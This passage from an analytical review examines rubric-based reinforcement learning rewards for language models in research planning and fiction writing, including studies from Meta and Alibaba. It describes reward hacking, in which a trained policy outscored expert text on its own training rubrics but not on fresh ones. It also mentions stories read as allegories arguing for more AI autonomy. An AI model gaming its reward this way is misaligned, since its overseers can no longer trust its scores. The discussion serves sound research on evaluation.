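The paper's headline improvement of up to 6% is measured against the simplest reward, which did worse than not rewriting the question. Over no rewriting, the gain is about 2 points. The rubric produced this gain. The program's graded score had already given GRPO plenty of differences to learn from, but it led to no improvement on its own. Training on that score alone also fitted the policy too closely to one setting. A policy trained with ten passages lost 3.0 points when tested with three, while the policies trained with a rubric lost at most 0.4.

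To check that the policy hadn't just learned to score well with the grader, Bansal and colleagues had two other judges, Mistral-7B and a model from the OpenCompass evaluation project, rate the final answers from 1 to 10. Both judges were given the correct answer but not the rubric. With three passages, the average rating, rescaled to between 0 and 1, rose from 0.743 without the rubric to 0.755 with it. Both judges rated the rubric-trained version higher at each of the three weights. The judges saw only answers written by a different model, never the policy's own wording, which rules out one common way of cheating.

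The gain is only about a tenth of a point on the ten-point scale, and it seems to rest on single training runs. The comparison also leaves out the original, unrewritten question. Most importantly, the title refers to non-verifiable domains, but the test used Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions with known answers, and a program checked for those answers as part of the reward. The study is better evidence for adding a few expert criteria to a verifiable reward than for using rubrics where no answer exists.

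### Coverage, sources and findings

Rubrics seem to capture the visible parts of long tasks fairly well. The evidence is strongest for coverage, because experts agreed that the research plans met more of the requirements. It is also good for sources. DR Tulu-8B's training included a separate citation reward, which split each answer into claims and had a language model judge whether the cited passage supported each one. This reward doesn't check whether the sources are right, so a claim still earns full credit if the agent correctly quotes a passage that is wrong.

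The researchers' own medical test, GeneticDiseasesQA, shows this difference. It contains 47 expert-written questions about disease-causing gene variants, such as whether a patient with a given variant might benefit from a treatment. DR Tulu-8B was competitive with systems built on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro in supporting its claims, using the right kind of evidence and relating its sources to one another. Those larger systems did better at including the facts experts expected. DR Tulu-8B still scored well above Qwen3-8B with the same search tools on every measure, but that lead includes the gains from imitating GPT-5.

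Questions with short known answers measure more directly whether the agent finds the truth. Rubric training used only questions that call for long answers, yet the agent's average accuracy on three sets of short-answer questions rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, with GPT-4.1 checking the answers against a key. Most of the gain came from WebWalkerQA, which requires searching through a website's pages, where accuracy rose from 31.9% to 39.0%. On SimpleQA, a set of single-fact questions, it rose from 75.5% to 75.9%. The agent seems to have become better at searching, which helps it find facts that are already written down. Deciding which of two conflicting studies to believe is a different skill, and none of these tests isolates it.

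The evidence on judgement is mixed. Experts found the trained research plans more thorough, and sound judgement includes checking for rival explanations. But it also includes leaving out work that isn't worth doing, and the plans got worse at that. The experts expected the trained plans to lead to better results in 73.4% of comparisons, but nobody carried out the plans.

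## Evidence from creative writing

Fiction and literary prose are the hardest test for rubric rewards because, unlike a research plan, a story can't be tried out to see whether it works. Its quality depends on what readers make of it, and readers disagree. Still, some of the evidence so far is positive. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, writing was the area where ordinary rubric training clearly made answers more appropriate, as judged by a language model.

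### Whether literary quality comes apart into criteria

The argument against criteria starts from the fact that good writing breaks rules. Charles Dickens opens *A Tale of Two Cities* with ten consecutive clauses that begin "it was". A sensible rubric for prose would penalise repetitive openings, so a grader applying it would mark the passage down. The rubric author could add "unless the repetition is effective", but then the grader would have to make the judgement that the rubric was meant to supply.

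A further objection is that the qualities of a story may not add up. Suppose short sentences suit a frantic scene and long ones suit a calm scene. Let $q(s, f)$ be the quality of the passage, where $s$ is 1 if the sentences are short and $f$ is 1 if the scene is frantic. Both good matches, $q(1,1)$ and $q(0,0)$, are worth 1, and both mismatches are worth 0. A weighted sum gives each feature a fixed number of points whatever the other feature is, so it always satisfies

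$$q(1,1) + q(0,0) = q(1,0) + q(0,1)$$

Here the left side is 2 and the right side is 0, so no choice of weights can describe even this simple preference.

When the prompt asks for a frantic scene, a rubric author can get around this by asking for short sentences. But an open request for a story leaves the choice of scene to the policy. The author could write one criterion that asks whether the rhythm suits the scene. That is the right question, but Zhang and colleagues call this kind of criterion presupposing in *QUBRIC*, because the grader needs an ear for prose to answer it.

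Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) note in *Rewarding Creativity* that people who rate creative writing often agree poorly. Readers can also disagree about what counts as a fault. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), expert writers marked up news articles and other passages and disagreed about which were "slop", meaning poor machine-made prose. A single reward has to favour some readers' preferences or average them all, and averaging may favour stories that nobody objects to but nobody likes best.

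Supporters can reply that editors and writing teachers regularly use criteria such as pace, point of view and dialogue, and that writers improve by listening to them. The professional screenwriters who judged stories for Li and colleagues explained their choices in terms of coherence, consistent characters and dramatic impact.

This reply is only partly right, because an editor usually finds the criteria that matter after reading a particular manuscript, whereas a rubric author has to list them before the story exists. The screenwriters also chose the better story as a whole and gave reasons for the choice, without being asked to add up separate marks. Rubric criteria of this sort are also better at finding faults than at recognising excellence, since a story can have consistent characters and a clear point of view and still be dull. Rubrics are therefore likely to help a weak writer become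 competent and to help much less after that, as *Chasing the Tail* predicts for any task where strong answers tie.

### Criteria written for each request

*Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) relies on criteria more heavily than the other writing projects, because its policy sees the rubric before it writes. Qwen3-32B produces each rubric in three stages. It first proposes 15 to 20 qualities that matter for the request, at least half of them specific to that request. It then merges overlapping qualities until 5 to 8 remain, so that the reward does not count the same quality twice. Finally, it describes 5 to 8 performance levels for each quality, with each level covering two points on the scale.

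The reward is the points earned divided by the maximum possible. A quality with eight levels therefore counts about 1.6 times as much as one with five, although the number of levels has no obvious connection to its importance.

The policies were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They were first trained to imitate Qwen3-32B on about 15,000 prompts, using the best of five answers to each prompt as judged by that prompt's rubric. They then went through reinforcement learning on about 4,000 more prompts, with Qwen3-32B as the grader. For new requests, a small model called RubricGen-4B writes the rubric, and the code adds it to the user's prompt.

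Zhao and colleagues tested the policies on WritingBench, a set of 1,000 requests in six areas, from finance to literature. A seven-billion-parameter model scores each answer by the benchmark's criteria. The table shows the smaller policy's scores across the stages of training.

| Training | All areas | Literature and art |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | 0.64 |
| Imitation without rubrics | 0.725 | 0.66 |
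| Imitation, rubrics written in one step | 0.719 | 0.65 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 0.766 | 0.78 |
| Imitation, rubrics written in three stages | 0.816 | 0.77 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 0.863 | 0.84 |

Most of the gain came before reinforcement learning, which added 0.047 of the total 0.182. Reinforcement learning added most in literature and art, where the argument against criteria implies it should add least. Either that argument is too pessimistic, or the scoring model rewards the same visible qualities in stories as in business reports.

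Other scores make the second explanation plausible. The trained four-billion-parameter model scored just above the far larger Kimi K2 (0.859). DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 0.796 unaided and, without extra training, 0.864 when it revised its answers using feedback based on RubricGen-4B's criteria. A large part of the score must therefore depend on knowing what the criteria are likely to be. GPT-5's HealthBench scores also rose when Yang and colleagues added criteria to its prompt.

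Four experts then scored anonymised answers. Their average score rose from 0.546 to 0.708 for the smaller policy and from 0.592 to 0.741 for the larger one. LongWriter-Zero, a 32-billion-parameter model trained for long texts, scored 0.684. This is good evidence that the policies did not merely exploit weaknesses in a language-model grader. But the experts used the same criteria, scale and method of adding up points as the models, so their scores confirm that the answers met the criteria, not that the experts would rather have read the trained model's answers. In the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the panel's preference reversed when the rubric was taken away.

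### Rewards from comparing whole stories

A grader can also pick the better of two stories without using a list of qualities. This fits the argument that quality belongs to the story as a whole, but GRPO requires a number for each story. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has a simple way to turn comparisons into numbers, which Li and colleagues at Alibaba adopted for fiction. For each prompt, the code randomly picks one of the policy's sampled stories as a reference. The grader compares every other story with the reference, and a story gets +1 if the grader judges it better and −1 if not.

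The grader never has to decide whether a story is a 7 or an 8, but the reward is coarse. With eight stories, there is a one-in-four chance that the reference is the best or the worst, in which case the other seven all receive the same reward and the policy learns nothing about how they differ.

The Alibaba researchers built their grader in three steps:

1. Professional screenwriters read more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations and chose the better one in each.
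2. Gemini 2.5 Pro analysed each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. The researchers kept about 1,400 pairs where it made the same choice both times and agreed with the screenwriter, and trained Qwen2.5 models to imitate its analyses.
3. Reinforcement learning then gave the grader +1 when its choice matched the recorded preference and −1 when it didn't. This stage used the remaining human choices and further pairs on which several strong models agreed.

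The third step trains the grader with verifiable rewards. Step-DeepResearch trained its grader similarly, but a stronger model supplied all the answers. Here some of the answers reflect human taste, though it is unclear how many. According to the main text, the screenwriters' choices were the starting point, but according to an appendix, language models produced most of the preference data.

On 500 new pairs, the largest version of the grader, with 32 billion parameters, agreed with screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 54.1% for a conventional reward model of the same size. Guessing would give 50%. The trained grader still disagreed with the screenwriters on almost a third of the pairs, though some of those disagreements are probably legitimate differences of taste.

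The policy was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained on about 30 billion tokens of story-related text and fine-tuned to imitate about 5,000 excerpts from published novels. Each prompt contained character profiles, the plot so far and an outline of what should happen next. Human annotators compared the model's continuations with those of other models on 300 new prompts.

| Opponent | Win | Tie | Loss |
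|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| The same model trained with a conventional reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

These results are the best evidence here that reinforcement learning can make models write fiction that people judge to be better. The first row matters most because both models had already been trained on the same stories and differed only in the reinforcement learning. The comparison with Gemini is harder to interpret because Gemini had no special training on this task.

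The Alibaba researchers attribute the success largely to the grader's detailed analysis of each story. But the policy received only the resulting +1 or −1, so the analysis can have helped only by making the grader's choices more accurate. The result therefore supports training a better judge on human preferences, but it provides little evidence that a policy learns to write from separate criteria. Ye and Benton's short-story experiment supports the same conclusion, since fine-tuning the grader worked much better than rubrics.

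### When the judge prefers the model's version

Published writing is a plentiful alternative to hiring expensive screenwriters. *Aligning Autoresearch*, a Meta report by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), uses existing expert prose to test and then correct the grader. Meta first described the writing part of the work in a blog post in September 2026 and published the full report on 30 October.

The researchers removed one section, such as the abstract or introduction, from published academic papers and asked Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 to write a replacement of about the same length. The same two models then compared the original with the replacement, seeing each pair in both orders. They preferred the model-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When the judges used rubrics that a model had written for each section, the model-written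 version scored higher every time.

These percentages count as errors only if the originals were better. The Meta researchers chose well-written papers and assumed this. A small check comes from *on slop 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Its author blindly ranked human paragraphs against a model's rewrites of them and preferred the human text in 90% of cases, while a language-model judge preferred it in 5%. This is one person's taste, but the gap is too wide to attribute to small differences of opinion.

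The rubrics failed because they listed the paper's claims, methods and results. A replacement that summarised the whole paper therefore earned most of the points, while the human author lost those points for deliberately leaving things out. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same bias towards completeness in medical rubrics.

### Aligning the grader with expert text

Li and colleagues at Meta did not write better criteria by hand. They improved the instructions that tell a model how to write a rubric. Each round works as follows:

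1. A model follows the current instructions and writes a rubric for each missing section.
2. A judge scores the expert's section and a model's section on that rubric. The gap is the expert's score minus the model's.
3. Another language model reads the instructions, the gap and the cases where the model's section won. It proposes a revision that should widen the gap, and the researchers tell it to rely on real quality instead of superficial signs of machine writing.

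The instructions have a maximum length, so revisions cannot just keep adding requirements. After seven rounds on eight papers, the researchers kept the best version. On five other papers, the average gap between the experts' scores and the model's went from −4.2 to +2.76 at its peak. About three quarters of the change came from lower scores for the model, whose average fell from 7.6 to 2.7, while the experts' average rose only from 3.4 to 5.0.

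The final criteria are few and nearly the same from paper to paper. They reward a section for serving its own purpose, being selective and being concise. This matters to the argument over decomposition because the criteria that worked describe the section as a whole, unlike the long lists of content they replaced. The criteria also need a capable judge. When the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 applied the learned rubrics for stories and Wikipedia articles, it still ranked the model's text above the human's.

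A rubric that favours human text might have learned to recognise human authorship rather than good writing. To test this, the researchers grouped human-written papers by writing quality and compared each group with GPT-5.6. The gap was 1.39 for the best-written papers, 0.95 for the middle group and 0.37 for the weakest. If the rubrics detected only human authorship, the three gaps should have been about the same.

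### What training against the new rubrics did

The policy was Qwen3.5-27B, and a Qwen3.8 model with 2.4 trillion parameters graded its work during GRPO on 2,244 paper sections. After the first round of training, the researchers learned a second set of rubrics from the remaining faults, trained on both sets, and then learned a third set that they used only for testing. GPT-5.6 was the evaluator. In the table, the expert's section always scores 10.

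| Model | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After the first round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| Final model | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

The first round looks like reward hacking. The policy overtook the experts on the rubrics it had trained on, but its score fell by a third on the second set and did not change on the third. More training on the first two sets only brought the second-set score back to where it had started. The only gain that did not come from training on the same rubrics was on the third set, where the score rose from 8.4 to 9.6. That puts a 27-billion-parameter model level with Claude Opus 5.5 on that set.

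The second column also shows how narrow a learned rubric can be. The untrained Qwen, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 all outscored the experts on it, although the researchers had built it to favour expert writing. They built it against one policy's output, so it apparently describes that policy's faults rather than what makes expert writing good. Repeating the cycle helps because each new set covers different faults, much like the repairs developers make to a judge in Karpathy's description. Like those repairs, the cycle remains vulnerable if the policy finds a fault that the next set misses.

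For fiction, the policy read a public-domain story up to the middle of a scene and had to continue it in the same voice. The rubrics were learned from works by well-regarded authors, including Pulitzer and Nobel winners. Training raised the policy's score from 2.8 to 8.2. The next-best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 6.8. But the researchers ran only one round for stories and tested on the same rubrics they had trained on. In the paper experiment, the score on the training rubrics rose to 11.0 while the score on the second set fell, so 8.2 may overstate the improvement.

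On sections of Wikipedia articles, training raised the score only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. The Meta researchers attribute this partly to a training grader that was too weak for the task.

### What 38 judgements can support

On 29 September 2026, Jason Weston, one of the report's authors, claimed on X that "we've solved the AI slop problem (!)". Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), a news article, pointed out that the human evidence consisted of 38 judgements and nobody outside Meta had yet tested the method.

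In 18 of those judgements, the researchers compared sections written for their own papers, without knowing which model had produced each one. They preferred the trained model 16 times and the untrained Qwen3.5-27B twice. In the other 20, they compared story continuations, again blind, and preferred the trained model 19 times.

The choice of opponent and judges is a bigger problem than the small samples. If the judgements were independent, 16 out of 18 is compatible with a true preference rate between about 65% and 99%, and 19 out of 20 with one between about 75% and almost 100%, so chance is a poor explanation for either result. Both comparisons were with the untrained version of the same model, so they show that training improved it, but not that anyone prefers its writing to the expert's or to a stronger model's. A claim to have solved the problem needs at least a preference over the expert's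 writing.

The judges had also designed the training and knew which faults it targeted. The untrained model tended to turn each section into a summary of the whole paper, which would be easy to spot in a blind test. Authors know better than anyone whether a section represents their paper correctly, so the 18 judgements are informative about accuracy. Only the other 20 judgements are evidence about literary style, and the researchers call the whole exercise a small preliminary study.

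### Style, and stories that resemble one another

The Meta researchers also used a program to count surface features of the stories that a rubric grader tends to overlook. They then trained another version of the policy, multiplying the rubric reward by a second reward from that program. The second reward was higher when a passage resembled its human counterpart.

| Feature of the stories | Human | Untrained | Rubric reward | Rubric and program |
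|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average sentence length, in words | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Different words as a share of all words | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Overall resemblance to human text | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

Rubric training nearly tripled the stories' rubric score but made them less like the human ones by these measures. The untrained model's sentences were too short, and training doubled their length, which made them too long. A plausible explanation is that the rubrics rewarded richer prose and longer sentences were an easy way to supply it. The second reward brought most of these features back towards the human figures without lowering the rubric score, though vocabulary became slightly narrower still.

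This mixture of a language-model reward and a program's check resembles the combinations of rubrics and verifiable rewards in other fields. It works here because the program can compare the output with expert text. The same reward would penalise original writing that is nothing like the reference, so it can make prose less obviously artificial but cannot detect a good new style.

Averages also can't show whether a model's stories are becoming more alike. A reward that scores one story at a time can't detect this, and neither can a reader who sees only one story. If sixteen sampled stories all end with the same twist and handle it well, each gets a high score, and the next update will probably make that twist more likely.

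In *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*, a Hacker News thread, a commenter quoted the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who had found that a large fraction of the stories could be read as allegories about chatbots, typically about the powerlessness of AI systems and the case for giving them more autonomy. According to Gwern, most judges did not notice this while reading the semifinalists. This is one reader's interpretation, and the contest did not compare models before and after rubric training, so it cannot show that such training causes stories to share a theme. If Gwern is right, though, judges who read stories one by one can miss a theme that many of them share.

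Repeated wording is easier to catch. *Antislop*, an ICLR 2026 paper, describes a system that compares the phrases a model uses most with human writing. It can then block those phrases as the model writes or train the model to use them less. A developer could use the same comparison to check a model after rubric training, but a list of overused phrases would not have caught the allegories.

### Briefs, prose and literature

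The evidence is strongest for gains in following a brief. Experts in Zhao and colleagues' study confirmed that the trained model's answers met more of the stated requirements. The Meta researchers preferred the trained model's paper sections mainly because those sections stuck to their purpose. These gains are useful to someone who wants a paper introduction or a scene that fits a given plot.

Training changes a model's style more easily than it improves it. A grader can learn from expert text to detect padding and poor selection, and people preferred the trained model's writing to the untrained model's. But the sentence lengths show that training can push prose past its target in ways the rubric score doesn't capture.

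The useful evidence on literary quality is that human readers preferred the Alibaba and Meta continuations. High scores from language models are weak evidence, since a Llama policy earned them for creative writing on Arena-Hard with useless answers. In both fiction studies, however, the prompt supplied the characters and situation, and the Alibaba prompts also supplied an outline, so readers judged how well a model continued someone else's story. Neither team asked them to compare the result with the published author's own continuation or to read a complete story invented by the trained model.
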